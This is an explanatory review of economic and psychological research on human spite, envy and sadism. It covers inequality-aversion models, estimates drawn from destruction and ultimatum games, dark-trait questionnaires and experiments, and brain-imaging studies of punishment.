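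Jeon and Mago also suggest that the effect of giving participants another activity could help explain why job programmes reduce arrests for violent crime. A short laboratory task is weak evidence for this, because a job also provides income, supervision and something to lose, any of which could reduce violence without affecting boredom.

Fear of retaliation should make spite rarer in daily life than in a game, while old grudges should make it more common, so researchers cannot convert a destruction rate of 5 percent into a rate of vandalism or malicious gossip. To test how well the games predict such behaviour, they would need to follow players over time and check whether those who destroyed a harmless stranger's money later had more disputes with neighbours or colleagues.

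## Estimating envy and spite from choices

A single decision to destroy money rarely reveals the motive, but many decisions at different prices and from different starting points can narrow it down. Economists write a formula for what a person might care about, then look for the numbers that best fit the person's choices. The most widely used formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. With two players, it is

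U = own money − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead).

Unlike in earlier formulas, α here measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. A person with a negative β enjoys being ahead.

Suppose a player can pay 1 to destroy 5 of someone else's money. If both start with 10, destroying leaves the player with 9 and the other person with 5. The player's utility changes from 10 to 9 − 4β, so the player destroys only if β is below −0.25. If the other person starts with 20 instead, the two end with 9 and 15. The player's utility changes from 10 − 10α to 9 − 6α, so the player destroys only if α is above 0.25. The same choice therefore indicates spite in the first case and envy in the second.

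Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, call preferences spiteful if α is positive and β is negative, that is, if the person wants the other to have less whether behind or ahead. This is not quite spite in the strict sense. Someone who would pay up to 20 cents to make anyone else lose a dollar has an α of 0.25 and a β of −0.25. So does someone who does not care about the other's loss as such but values each dollar of lead at 25 cents. The two make the same choice in every two-player game, so those choices cannot distinguish them. Only someone willing to pay at least a dollar for each dollar the other loses reveals more than a taste for being ahead.

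### Why the original model excludes spite

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. They write that people with a negative β "clearly exist" but leave them out because such people would hardly affect outcomes in the paper's games. For example, a responder considering a low offer in the ultimatum game is behind, so only α matters.

They make a similar argument about public goods games. They calculate that a free-rider would pay to punish a cooperator only if β were implausibly negative. With four players and a punishment ratio of 1 to 3, as in the sixteen-city experiment, β would have to be −1.5 or lower by their formula.

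The difficulty is greater still, because the formula includes only the free-rider's lead over the punished player. For each token the target loses, the free-rider pays a third of a token. The lead over the target grows by two thirds, but the lead over each of the other two players shrinks by a third. The total lead stays the same, so in this model a free-rider who is ahead of everyone would never punish a cooperator, however negative β is. If the model is right about how people compare themselves with a group, those who punished cooperators in Muscat or Athens were not simply trying to get ahead of everyone, and revenge or hostility towards one particular member is a better explanation.

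Fehr and Schmidt chose α and β to match earlier ultimatum experiments. A responder in their model refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). They assumed that 30 percent of people have an α of 0 and accept any offer, 30 percent have 0.5 and require at least a quarter, 30 percent have 1 and require at least a third, and 10 percent have 4 and require at least 44 percent. They inferred β from what proposers offered, and gave a β of 0 to the 30 percent who offered the least. A proposer who enjoyed being ahead would also offer little, so that group could include any number of spiteful people.

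### One person in five

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, interpreted low offers as spite. In his model, each person has a number a between −1 and 1, which is negative for spiteful people and positive for altruists. Person i gives person j's money a weight of

(aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people's attitude toward someone depends on what that person is like. If λ is above 0, people are kinder to altruists and nastier to spiteful people.

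Levine used 130 decisions from the final round of an ultimatum experiment in four countries. He assumed three types of proposer, each making a different demand, so the share of each type is the share of proposers who made that demand. The last column of the table is based on his estimates, with λ = 0.45, for a stranger whose a is the average, −0.21.

| Type | Share | Demand out of 10 | a | Most they would pay to destroy a stranger's dollar |
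|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | 20% | About 7 or more | −0.90 | 69 cents |
| Normal | 52% | About 6 | −0.22 | 22 cents |
| Altruistic | 28% | About 5 | 0.29 | Nothing |

Levine needed λ because simple spite does not fit the data. The refusal rates imply that normal players were indifferent between accepting 3 out of 10 and refusing it. Without λ, a must then be −3/7, since 3 − 7 × 3/7 is zero. But normal players demanded 6, and a proposer that spiteful would get a higher expected utility from demanding 7 (3.71) than from demanding 6 (3.43). With λ, normal players can be less spiteful in general and still refuse 3, because a demand for 7 shows that the proposer is spiteful.

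Levine also tested the estimates on a second game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a pot or let it double. He used the last move to estimate how altruistic the altruists were, and his model then fitted the earlier moves much better than one in which everyone is selfish.

The estimates predict behavior in destruction games poorly. According to the table, the 72 percent of people who are spiteful or normal would all pay 1 to destroy 5 of a stranger's money. At that price, no more than about a quarter of Abbink and Herrmann's players did so, even when the loss could be blamed on chance. Very few of the Slovak students deciding alone destroyed money, even at a lower price.

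Levine probably treated too many greedy proposers as spiteful, though he had some reason to. At the acceptance rates he used, demanding $5 earned a proposer $5.00 on average, demanding $6 earned $4.80 and demanding $7 earned $4.55. A proposer who knew these rates and demanded $7 was in effect paying 45 cents to leave the responder with less. But a selfish proposer who slightly underestimated the risk of refusal would have done the same, much as confused bidders in a contest can look spiteful. Fehr and Schmidt add that Levine's model cannot explain why dictators give money away. Nobody in the model values another person's dollar as much as their own, so every dictator should keep everything.

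### Letting the choices define the types

Charness and Rabin (2002) proposed a model that combines the two approaches. Utility is a weighted average of the two players' money,

U = (1 − w) × own money + w × other's money.

The weight w can depend on whether the person is ahead or behind, and it falls if the other player has behaved badly. Without this last effect, the model is the same as Fehr and Schmidt's, with w equal to β when ahead and −α when behind. A spiteful person has a negative w in both positions.

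Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, added a term for rewarding kindness to the model and estimated it from the choices of 160 Swiss university students. Each student made 117 choices between two divisions of money and repeated them three months later. In 78 of the 117, the other player had first made a kind or unkind move. In one case, the other player could have given the student 590 points and kept 880. Instead, they made the student choose between 450 for the student and 1,020 for the other player, or 210 and 720. The second option gives the student 240 fewer points and the other player 300 fewer. If students pick it more often after the unkind move than without it, the difference measures their desire for revenge.

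Bruhin and colleagues analysed the choices with a finite-mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own weights and its own tendency to make mistakes. The researcher does not decide in advance what the types are like. For any proposed set of types, a computer calculates how probable each student's choices would be under each type. It then searches for the weights and population shares that make everyone's choices together most probable.

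Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular student belongs to each type. Suppose half of all students are type A and a tenth are type B. The probability of making this student's choices is 1 in 1,000 for type A and 1 in 50 for type B. If students of other types would almost never make these choices, the probability that the student is type B is about 0.1 × 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.001), or 80 percent.

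Dividing the students into three types gave the clearest classification, and almost every student clearly belonged to one type. With two or four types, the estimates changed considerably between sessions. The table shows how much each type would pay to change the other person's money by a dollar.

| Type | Share | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents to add a dollar | 19 cents to add a dollar |
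| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents to add a dollar | 7 cents to add a dollar |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | No significant effect | About 30 cents to destroy a dollar |

Bruhin and colleagues give 78 cents for the last figure, which seems to be a slip. Nunnari and Pozzi report an α of 0.437 for this type. Someone who is behind then puts a weight of 1.437 on their own money and −0.437 on the other person's, so they would pay at most 0.437/1.437, or about 30 cents, to reduce the other person's money by a dollar.

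The third type is envious rather than spiteful. Its members pay to harm richer people, but the weight they put on a poorer person's money, although negative, is not significantly different from zero. That estimate comes from only about 19 students. A group as small as the 1.7 percent whom Staněk and colleagues classified as spiteful would be about three people in this sample, too few to form their own type. The study therefore provides good evidence against a large spiteful group but little evidence about a very small one.

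Revenge mattered less to the Swiss students than whether they were ahead or behind. This seems to conflict with the finding that Czech and Slovak students readily burned money in return, but those students could do so for free, while the Swiss students had to pay. Letting someone choose between two poor options may also be a milder provocation than burning their money.

In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) studied a broader group of 1,731 Swiss adults, who could pay to raise or lower another person's payoff. The researchers grouped people with similar choices, without assuming any utility function. In each of four data sets, 45 to 53 percent were averse to inequality, 30 to 42 percent were altruistic and 10 to 24 percent were mostly selfish. About half the adults were therefore generally willing to pay to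 make a richer person poorer, but they would also pay to help a poorer one, which a spiteful person would not do.

Fehr and colleagues found no spiteful group. When they allowed more groups, the new ones contained less than 2 percent of people in three of the four data sets and were hard to interpret. The method assigns everyone to the nearest group, so it could also have put a few spiteful people in one of the larger ones.

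Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, review the wider literature and conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind, while a minority are purely selfish. They count a willingness to pay to hurt others as a social preference, so their conclusion does not imply that most people are kind.

### Averages and what they hide

Nunnari and Pozzi pooled 289 estimates of α (aversion to having less than others) and β (aversion to having more) from 40 articles. The average α was 0.47 (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.64) and the average β was 0.33 (0.27 to 0.40). Someone with these values would pay up to 32 cents to take a dollar from a richer person and up to about 50 cents to give a dollar to a poorer one. They would pay $1 to destroy $5 of another person's money if they had $10 and the other person had $20, but not if both had $10.

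Of the 144 estimates of β, 20 were negative, 12 of them significantly. Each estimate usually summarises a whole sample, so the 14 percent that were negative cannot be read as the share of people who are spiteful. An average can also hide a minority with the opposite preference. Across the three Swiss student types, α averages −0.04, which suggests that students are on average slightly generous to richer people, although about one in eight would pay to make them poorer.

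The estimates also depend on the task. Estimates of α averaged 0.63 when the other player also made decisions, as in the ultimatum game, and 0.12 when participants only chose between divisions of money. This is probably because α also captures anger at the other player in such games. Applying Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the average minimum amounts participants would accept in Blount's experiment gives an α of about 0.70 when the other player had chosen the division and 0.16 when a computer had. If participants had disliked only the inequality, α would have been the same in both cases.

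β changes in the opposite direction, averaging 0.11 in games and 0.31 in individual choices. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people in games tend to see each other as opponents. They also suggest that people feel worse about being ahead when the outcome is entirely their own doing. In either case, β is not a fixed trait, and someone could have a negative β towards a rival and a positive one towards a passive stranger.

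Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested whether a person's parameters carry over from one game to another. They estimated each participant's α from an ultimatum game and β from a dictator game, then used them to predict that person's choices in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The model predicted average behaviour fairly well but individual behaviour much less well. According to Nunnari and Pozzi, the averages were 1.18 for α and 0.47 for β, and a person's α was unrelated to their β. The test provides no evidence about spite, because the tasks could only produce values of β from 0 to 1 and a spiteful participant would have appeared merely selfish.

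Types may predict better than this suggests. Fehr and colleagues used their three groups to predict choices left out of the estimates, and were right 66.5 to 72.5 percent of the time. Separate estimates for each person did about equally well (67.9 to 70.4 percent). But these were also choices between divisions of money, which are easier to predict than behaviour in a different game. When Bruhin and colleagues tested their predictions in different games, the students who were averse to being behind sometimes repaid another player's trust at a cost to themselves, which their estimated weights ruled out.

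### Noise and the choice of menu

Random mistakes can look like spite. Most of these models allow for mistakes by assuming that a person destroys with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−σD)),

where D is the utility the person gains by destroying and σ measures how consistently they choose the better option. If σ is 0, they choose at random. A selfish person who must pay 1 to destroy has a D of −1. If σ is 2, this person still destroys 12 percent of the time, which is close to the rate in several one-sided destruction games. If the price falls to 0.25, the rate rises to 38 percent. A careless selfish person therefore destroys more when destruction is cheaper, just as a spiteful one would.

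To distinguish spiteful people from selfish people who destroy others' money by mistake, an experimenter can increase the damage while keeping the price constant. This should make only the spiteful people more willing to destroy. The experimenter can also let people pay the same price to help, an option selfish people would choose by mistake as often as they destroyed.

Noise may also explain some of the negative estimates of β. Nunnari and Pozzi find that less precise estimates tend to be lower, and the average rises from 0.33 to 0.40 when they adjust for this. Selective publication is one possible cause. Another is that estimates have much more room to err below 0 than above 1, where people would throw money away just to reduce their own lead. The lowest estimate in the collection is −2.12. If it were correct, the average member of that sample would pay up to 68 cents to take a dollar away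 from someone poorer, which is hard to believe when so few people destroy a stranger's money at far lower prices. Bruhin and colleagues excluded 14 of their original 174 students because their choices switched back and forth too often for the model to estimate their preferences.

Many common tasks cannot detect a negative β. In a standard dictator game, someone with a β of 0 and someone with a β of −0.5 both keep everything. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to let people who are ahead pay to get further ahead. Suppose a participant has 10 and the other person has 6. Paying 1 to destroy 5 requires a β below −0.25, paying 1 to destroy 3 requires a β below −0.5, and paying 1 to destroy 2 requires a β below −1. A participant who accepts only the first of these offers has a β between −0.5 and −0.25. The same offers measure α when the other person is richer.

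The Swiss students were ahead in 13 choices and behind in another 13, whichever option they picked. These choices could have revealed weights as low as −3, so finding no spiteful type among the students is better evidence against spite than a positive average β from tasks that cannot distinguish spiteful people from selfish ones.

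## Everyday sadism and dark personality traits

Researchers can infer spite by fitting models to people's choices, but psychologists more often use questionnaires about how much people enjoy hurting others or what they would put up with to harm someone. People who score high tend to do more harm in the laboratory, though the link is modest and the best-known experiments are small.

### What the questionnaires ask

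In 2002, Paulhus and Williams coined the term "Dark Triad" for narcissism (inflated self-importance), Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Many psychologists now add everyday sadism, a tendency to enjoy causing or watching other people's suffering, to make a "Dark Tetrad". They study these traits as matters of degree in ordinary people, not as diagnoses.

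| Questionnaire | What it measures | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Short Sadistic Impulse Scale | Enjoyment of hurting others | "Hurting people is exciting" |
| Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies | Enjoyment of causing or watching harm | "In video games, I like the realistic blood spurts" |
| Short Dark Tetrad | All four dark traits, with seven items each | Enjoying a live fist fight (sadism) |
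| Spitefulness Scale | Willingness to suffer harm in order to cause it | Taking a punch so that a disliked person gets two |
| Dark factor scale | What the dark traits have in common | "I'll say anything to get what I want" |

The Spitefulness Scale comes closest to measuring spite in the strict sense. Marcus and colleagues developed it with 946 students and 297 other adults, and cut it from 31 items to 17. One item, which appears in Washington State University's *10 Scientific Facts About Spite*, is about being willing to take one punch so that someone the respondent dislikes takes two. Another is about making one's own yard look worse because a neighbour complained about it. Both targets are people the respondent dislikes or has quarrelled with, so a high score may reflect grudges more than a wish to harm strangers.

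Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues (2025), in *Spitefulness and envy*, found that people who scored higher on the scale were also more prone to malicious envy, the kind that makes someone want to bring the envied person down. They suggest that a self-centred view of fairness partly explains the link, because spiteful people care about how others treat them but not much about how they treat others.

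*Screening for Dark Personalities*, which introduced the Short Dark Tetrad, found that the four dark traits overlap, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.51 among 660 Canadian students. To separate sadism from psychopathy, the test's developers dropped items about physically hurting people and kept ones about watching violence. This made the two traits easier to tell apart, but a fan of boxing films can score fairly high on sadism without wanting to hurt anyone. Men scored about one standard deviation higher than women on the sadism scale.

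Most people score low on sadism questionnaires. In a sample of 99 students in Ulm, Germany, answers to six sadism items averaged 2.04 on a scale from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (completely true), with a standard deviation of 0.82. Researchers often describe someone one standard deviation above the average as high in sadism. In Ulm that person would have scored about 2.9, well below the midpoint of 4. The people described as high in sadism in such studies are therefore mostly people who reject the statements less firmly than others do.

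More people agree with some extreme statements than these averages suggest. Among more than 37,000 people who answered one set of dark-trait items, over 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. This item describes spite almost exactly, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing with it, and "some people" may make them think of a murderer or an abusive parent. Clinical psychopathy is rarer, at perhaps 2 percent of the population or slightly more.

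### Killing bugs

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tested whether sadism scores predict behavior. In their first experiment, 71 psychology students thought they were in a study of tolerance for challenging jobs. They chose among killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring painful ice water.

Students who chose to kill bugs received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the bugs into the machine one at a time and grind them up. The grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

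Nineteen students chose to kill bugs, 19 to help kill them, 24 to clean toilets and 9 to endure the ice water. A sadism score one standard deviation higher roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill, which would take a typical student's chance from 27 percent to about 43 percent. Sensitivity to disgust did not explain the result.

The estimate is imprecise, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.10) when Buckels and colleagues left out their adjustments for gender and fear of bugs. None of the four jobs was pleasant, so some students may have killed bugs only because they minded it less than scrubbing a toilet. The task also cannot identify spite, because students gave up nothing to kill the bugs.

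### Working for the chance to hurt someone

The second experiment added a cost. Another 71 students played a reaction game on a computer, supposedly against a student in another room. Before each of eight rounds, each player chose how loud a blast of noise the other would hear after losing, from 0 (silence) to 10 (90 decibels). The winner could then deliver the blast for up to five seconds. There was no opponent. The computer always set its noise level to 0 and let the student win six rounds.

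Of these students, 32 could deliver a blast by pressing a key. The other 39 first had to count how often a letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text each time they wanted to punish the opponent, but they could skip both the counting and the blast. The table shows how traits correlated with the strength of the blasts in the first group and with the number of times students in the second group chose to count letters to deliver one, after adjusting for gender.

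| Trait | Strength of free blasts | Times worked to blast |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Concern for others | −0.38 | −0.35 |

The opponent never attacked, so revenge does not explain these blasts, and fear probably does not explain those in later rounds. Among students who could blast for free, those with higher sadism scores also tended to become more aggressive once they had seen that the opponent was harmless (0.42). These results are better evidence of a taste for harm than those from the bug task. They are also closer to evidence of spite, because other students had to count letters in nonsense text before they could blast, which took some effort.

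Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists were willing to work to hurt an innocent person, but the evidence for "only" is weak. With so few students, the correlation of 0.40 for sadism is hard to distinguish from the 0.22 for psychopathy. When the analysis included all four dark traits and gender, the link between sadism and working to hurt someone was not significant (p = 0.08), and without gender it was weaker (p = 0.14). The reported statistics also imply that this analysis used only about 27 of the 39 students.

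Other evidence does support a link between sadism and unprovoked aggression. In an earlier experiment cited by Buckels and colleagues, Reidy and colleagues (2011) measured how quickly participants responded to cruel images after seeing a positive word, a method that did not depend on people admitting to cruelty. Quicker responses predicted noise blasts against an opponent who had not provoked the participant. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) found in a series of studies that sadism predicted aggression even after they accounted for impulsivity and other dark traits. According to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, sadistic participants were often as aggressive towards innocent people as towards people who had insulted or rejected them.

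### Does enjoyment cause the harm?

In the bug experiment, students rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt after the task. Students with high sadism scores reported more pleasure if they had killed bugs than if they had chosen another job, while the choice made no difference for students with low scores. Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure.

These ratings do not show that killing bugs made anyone happy. The students chose their own jobs, so the ones who killed bugs may already have been in a better mood. "Excited" and "aroused" could also describe someone who was nervous about what they had just done.

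In *Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues, 2024), 120 people in Maastricht did a bug-grinding task and a noise-blasting task and rated their enjoyment after each. In the noise task, participants thought they were disrupting another person's game, but they were watching a recording of an actor. PsyPost reports that 11 percent felt more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20 percent after blasting noise. People who scored high on coldheartedness, the unemotional side of psychopathy, enjoyed grinding bugs more but did not grind more of them. Narcissistic people delivered fewer blasts, whereas in the Buckels experiment they had delivered stronger blasts when doing so took no work.

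The result for coldheartedness fits poorly with the idea that pleasure drives cruelty, since people who enjoy something more would normally do it more. Participants may not have known beforehand that they would enjoy causing harm, or may have held back because an experimenter was present. Either way, enjoyment measured after the harm could be a by-product of it rather than a motive for it.

Chester and colleagues provide better evidence for pleasure as a motive. Sadistic participants felt more pleasure while they were being aggressive, which statistically accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression. They felt this pleasure only if they thought the target was suffering, which suggests that they enjoyed more than just pressing the button. Afterwards, however, they felt worse. Pleasure could still have been their motive, since people often repeat things that leave them feeling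 worse.

### Traits and destruction games

Most of these tasks rely on deception, and participants who suspect that the victim is not real can choose the harmful option without being cruel. Destruction games avoid this problem if the other player exists and the money is real.

In *Self-reported spite predicts spiteful behavior in an online crowd-sourced sample* (Gordon and Birney, 2024), 113 people in Britain played a joy-of-destruction game and then completed the Spitefulness Scale. People with higher scores were more likely to pay to destroy someone else's money, and among those who did, higher scorers spent more. This is the most direct evidence that the scale measures something about behaviour. But everyone played the game first, so some people may have described themselves as spiteful because they had just destroyed a stranger's money.

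Raihani and Deutchman (2017), whose work Jeon and Mago review, linked Dark Triad scores to destruction, especially in competitive settings. Participants in India scored higher than participants in the United States and were also more likely to harm others. Personality may not explain the difference between the countries, since the two groups may use a rating scale differently, and the same sum of money may matter more to one group.

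Two studies produced conflicting results on whether sadism predicts antisocial punishment. Pfattheicher and Schindler (2015) had the 99 Ulm students play six rounds of a public goods game with nearly the same rules as the sixteen-city experiment, but in groups that changed every round. Before playing, students wrote about either their own death or a visit to the dentist. Writing about death increased antisocial punishment, but only among students with relatively high sadism scores. Sadism did not predict punishment of free-riders, which suggests that sadism is not just a general readiness to punish.

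Pfattheicher and Schindler argue that sadists hurt cooperative people to restore their self-esteem when something threatens it. The stakes were tiny, however, as the average student spent only about 3 cents on antisocial punishment in the whole game. The result is also an interaction between a trait and a treatment in a fairly small sample, and such findings often fail to replicate. In *Sadism, the Intuitive System, and Antisocial Punishment in the Public Goods Game*, Pfattheicher and colleagues argue from two further experiments that sadists punish cooperators intuitively.

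*The effects of dark tetrad and hexaco traits on laboratory-induced malice behaviors* (2023) found that none of the four dark traits predicted harm to cooperative opponents. Its 141 participants played a modified joy-of-destruction game in which they started with more than, less than or the same amount as their opponent. Psychopathy predicted more revenge among players who started with less, but less revenge among those who started with the same or more. A trait's effect on revenge may therefore depend on whether someone is ahead or behind.

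Studies of the Big Five, the standard dimensions of normal personality, have also produced mixed results. Kessler and colleagues (2012), again reviewed by Jeon and Mago, found more destruction among people open to new experiences and less among extraverted or neurotic people. In the 2023 study, openness predicted less revenge. The two studies measured different kinds of harm, but they give little reason to regard openness as a stable cause of destruction.

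### One dark factor

Because dark traits overlap, some psychologists have proposed a single underlying disposition, the dark factor or D. *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences* (Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023) describes D as a tendency to pursue one's own advantage while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. In the study, about 2,700 German adults answered 70 questions measuring D and, about 110 days later, made six choices about dividing real money with a stranger.

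People with higher D scores gave the stranger less weight, with a correlation of −0.27. Of 58 other traits and beliefs, including sadism, only the view that life is a ruthless competition noticeably improved the prediction once D was known. Self-reported traits explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how people divided the money.

These choices mostly measure selfishness. In four of the six, a selfish person and someone who wants to beat the stranger by as much as possible would choose the same division. In another, participants received 85 points whatever they chose and could leave the stranger with anything from 15 to 85, so harming the stranger cost them nothing. Harm cost participants money only in the remaining choice, where they could take 100 points and leave the stranger 50, or take 85 and leave 15. The second option cost them 30 cents and the stranger 70. A correlation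 based on all six choices therefore cannot show whether sadism predicts willingness to pay for harm better than D does.

### A few cruel people or many ordinary ones

Some findings suggest that a small minority does much of the harm. In the Ulm experiment, about a third of the students punished a cooperator at least once, but the standard deviation of spending on such punishment (8.3 tokens) was nearly three times the average (3.0), which means a few students spent far more than the rest. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* reports an experiment in which people could repeatedly harm anonymous strangers at no cost and without anyone being able to tell. Most people behaved consistently over time, and most did either no harm or as much as they could.

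Questionnaires may not reliably identify the minority who destroy other people's money. Suppose a tenth of people would destroy a stranger's money, and a dark-trait score correlates at 0.3 with their readiness to do so. If both the score and the readiness are normally distributed, only about 22 percent of people in the top tenth of scores would destroy money. About 78 percent of destroyers would score below the top tenth, many of them with ordinary scores.

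Situations can have larger effects than these traits. In the button game, giving the other player a working button had an effect on attacks equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. But hiding Slovak students' choices within a group had an effect equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.16, which is smaller than the correlation between D and how people divide money. These comparisons are rough because experimenters can make a situation as mild or extreme as they choose.

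Many people harm others when they fear an attack or want to retaliate, and most of them may have ordinary personalities. Unprovoked harm, by contrast, is more likely to come from a minority who do it consistently. The all-or-nothing pattern in *Measuring the distribution of spitefulness* suggests this, although participants in that experiment paid nothing to harm others.

Jeon and Mago suggest that some people like to influence others' outcomes, whether by improving or worsening them. They point out that 16 percent of the Namibian herders who destroyed money also contributed more than the median in a public goods game. But if destruction were unrelated to cooperativeness, that figure should have been closer to half. The herders who destroyed money therefore seem to have been less cooperative than their neighbours in general. This fits a lasting difference between people better than it fits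 a liking for influence.

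## Brain imaging and anger

People may not admit, or even know, that they enjoy hurting someone, so some researchers have looked for signs of enjoyment in the brain. Most scanned people who were punishing a cheat or reacting to unfair treatment. The results fit the idea that people want to punish those who wrong them, but do not establish that punishing feels good. They also have little bearing on harm to strangers who have done nothing wrong.

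### Punishing a cheat

In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*, De Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues (2004) scanned 15 men using positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow in the brain with a weakly radioactive tracer. Each man played a trust game with a series of anonymous partners. He and his partner each started with 10 units of money. If he sent his 10, the experimenter quadrupled them, so the partner then had 50 and could send back half or nothing.

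If a partner sent nothing back, the man had a minute to decide how many punishment points to assign, up to 20. Both players received another 20 units, which left the partner with 70 and the man with 20. Each man met four partners who kept everything, each time under different rules. The table covers the 14 men who trusted their partners. Its last column refers to the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal (upper) striatum. The striatum lies deep in the brain and responds to rewards.

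| Who decided to keep the money | Cost of each point to the punisher | Loss to the partner | Men who punished | Caudate activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | 1 | 2 | 12 of 14 | Above average |
| The partner | 0 | 2 | 14 of 14 | Above average |
| The partner | 0 | 0 (symbolic) | Could not take money | Below average |
| A random device | 1 | 2 | 3 of 14 | Below average |

Activity was above average only when the men wanted to punish and could take money from the partner. Dislike of having less cannot explain this pattern by itself, because the gap in money was just as large when a random device had made the decision.

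Men with more caudate activity also spent more on punishment when they had to pay for it. Since heavier punishment might have caused the activity, de Quervain and colleagues looked at the 11 men who had imposed the maximum punishment when it was free. Among them, those with the most caudate activity during free punishment spent the most when punishment was costly. The researchers conclude that the activity reflects how much satisfaction each man expected from punishing.

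Eleven people are very few for such a conclusion. The reported significance level (p < 0.002) implies a correlation of about 0.8, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.95. It may well be at the lower end. The correlation comes from a slightly different spot in the caudate than the main result, and if the researchers picked that spot because the correlation was strongest there, chance will have inflated the estimate.

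A scan also compares thousands of locations at once, so some will differ by chance. Of the five comparisons that showed caudate activity, only the one combining all four conditions passed a threshold that corrects for this.

Even if the men expected satisfaction, they may not have expected to enjoy the partner's loss. De Quervain and colleagues point out that effective punishment might just have spared the men the bad feeling of letting a cheat go unpunished.

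### Unfair offers and unfair players

Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned 19 people as they responded to offers from human partners and from a computer. The experimenters had fixed the offers in advance, and half of the offers gave the responder only $1 to $3 out of $10. Unfair offers from people produced more activity in the anterior insula, an area associated with pain, disgust and anger, than the same offers from a computer. An offer of $1 also produced more activity there than an offer of $2.

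Participants with stronger insula activity refused more of the unfair offers, with a correlation of 0.45 for the right insula and 0.39 for the left. Sanfey and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-tailed test, neither correlation would be significant at the 5 percent level.

A later experiment makes it less likely that this activity reflects a wish to harm. *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* reports scans of 15 people playing the version in which a refusal costs the proposer nothing. They refused about 45 percent of unfair offers, and the right anterior insula was active when they did. The insula therefore seems to respond to unfair treatment, whether or not the responder can reduce the proposer's earnings.

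Sanfey and colleagues also suggested that part of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral area, helps people put money first and accept a bad offer. In *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward*, researchers used magnetic pulses to interfere with the right dorsolateral area, and participants then punished greedy divisions less when punishment was costly. This is evidence against the suggestion, because participants should have punished more if the area had been holding back their anger. Stimulation is better evidence of cause than a scan, because the experimenter changes brain activity instead of only recording it.

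People may also be pleased when somebody else does the punishing. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (Singer, Seymour and colleagues, 2006), 16 men and 16 women played a game with two actors, one of whom returned generous amounts of money and the other very little. Participants then lay in a scanner and saw signals showing which actor was about to get a painful electric shock to the hand.

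When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in areas that also respond to one's own pain. When the unfair player was in pain, this response was only slightly weaker in women but disappeared in men. Men also had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral (lower) striatum, when the unfair player was in pain than when the fair player was. This difference was larger in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge.

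Singer and colleagues interpret this as satisfaction at seeing justice done. But the result is a difference between two conditions, which could arise because activity rose when an unfair person was hurt or because it fell when a likeable person was. They also used a loose statistical threshold, with no correction for the number of locations tested. They want further experiments before anyone concludes that the sexes differ, partly because physical pain may appeal to men more than other punishments would.

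### What activity in a reward region shows

Inferring a feeling from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, explains that the inference is not logically valid, although it can provide some evidence. How much it provides follows from Bayes' rule:

P(pleasure | activity) = P(activity | pleasure) × P(pleasure) / P(activity).

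Suppose a region is active in 80 percent of the tasks that people enjoy and 40 percent of those they do not. Someone who initially put the probability that punishing is enjoyable at 50 percent should raise it to 67 percent after seeing the region active during punishment. If the region were active in only 5 percent of the tasks that people do not enjoy, the probability would rise to 94 percent. Activity in the region is therefore stronger evidence of enjoyment when it is rarer in tasks that people do not enjoy.

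Insula activity is weak evidence of any particular feeling, because several different mental processes can produce it. Poldrack objected for this reason to a newspaper article that drew conclusions about people's feelings from insula activity, in a letter to the *New York Times* that 44 other neuroscientists signed. The anger or disgust that Sanfey and colleagues inferred is plausible mainly because people report such feelings when they get unfair offers.

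The striatum, too, is active for many reasons. According to *Neural bases of reward anticipation in healthy individuals*, its ventral part tracks the likely value of a future reward, while its dorsal part helps select the action that will lead to the best outcome. *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activation Is Associated with Memory Formation for Predictable Rewards* reports more activity in the ventral striatum after unexpected rewards than after expected ones.

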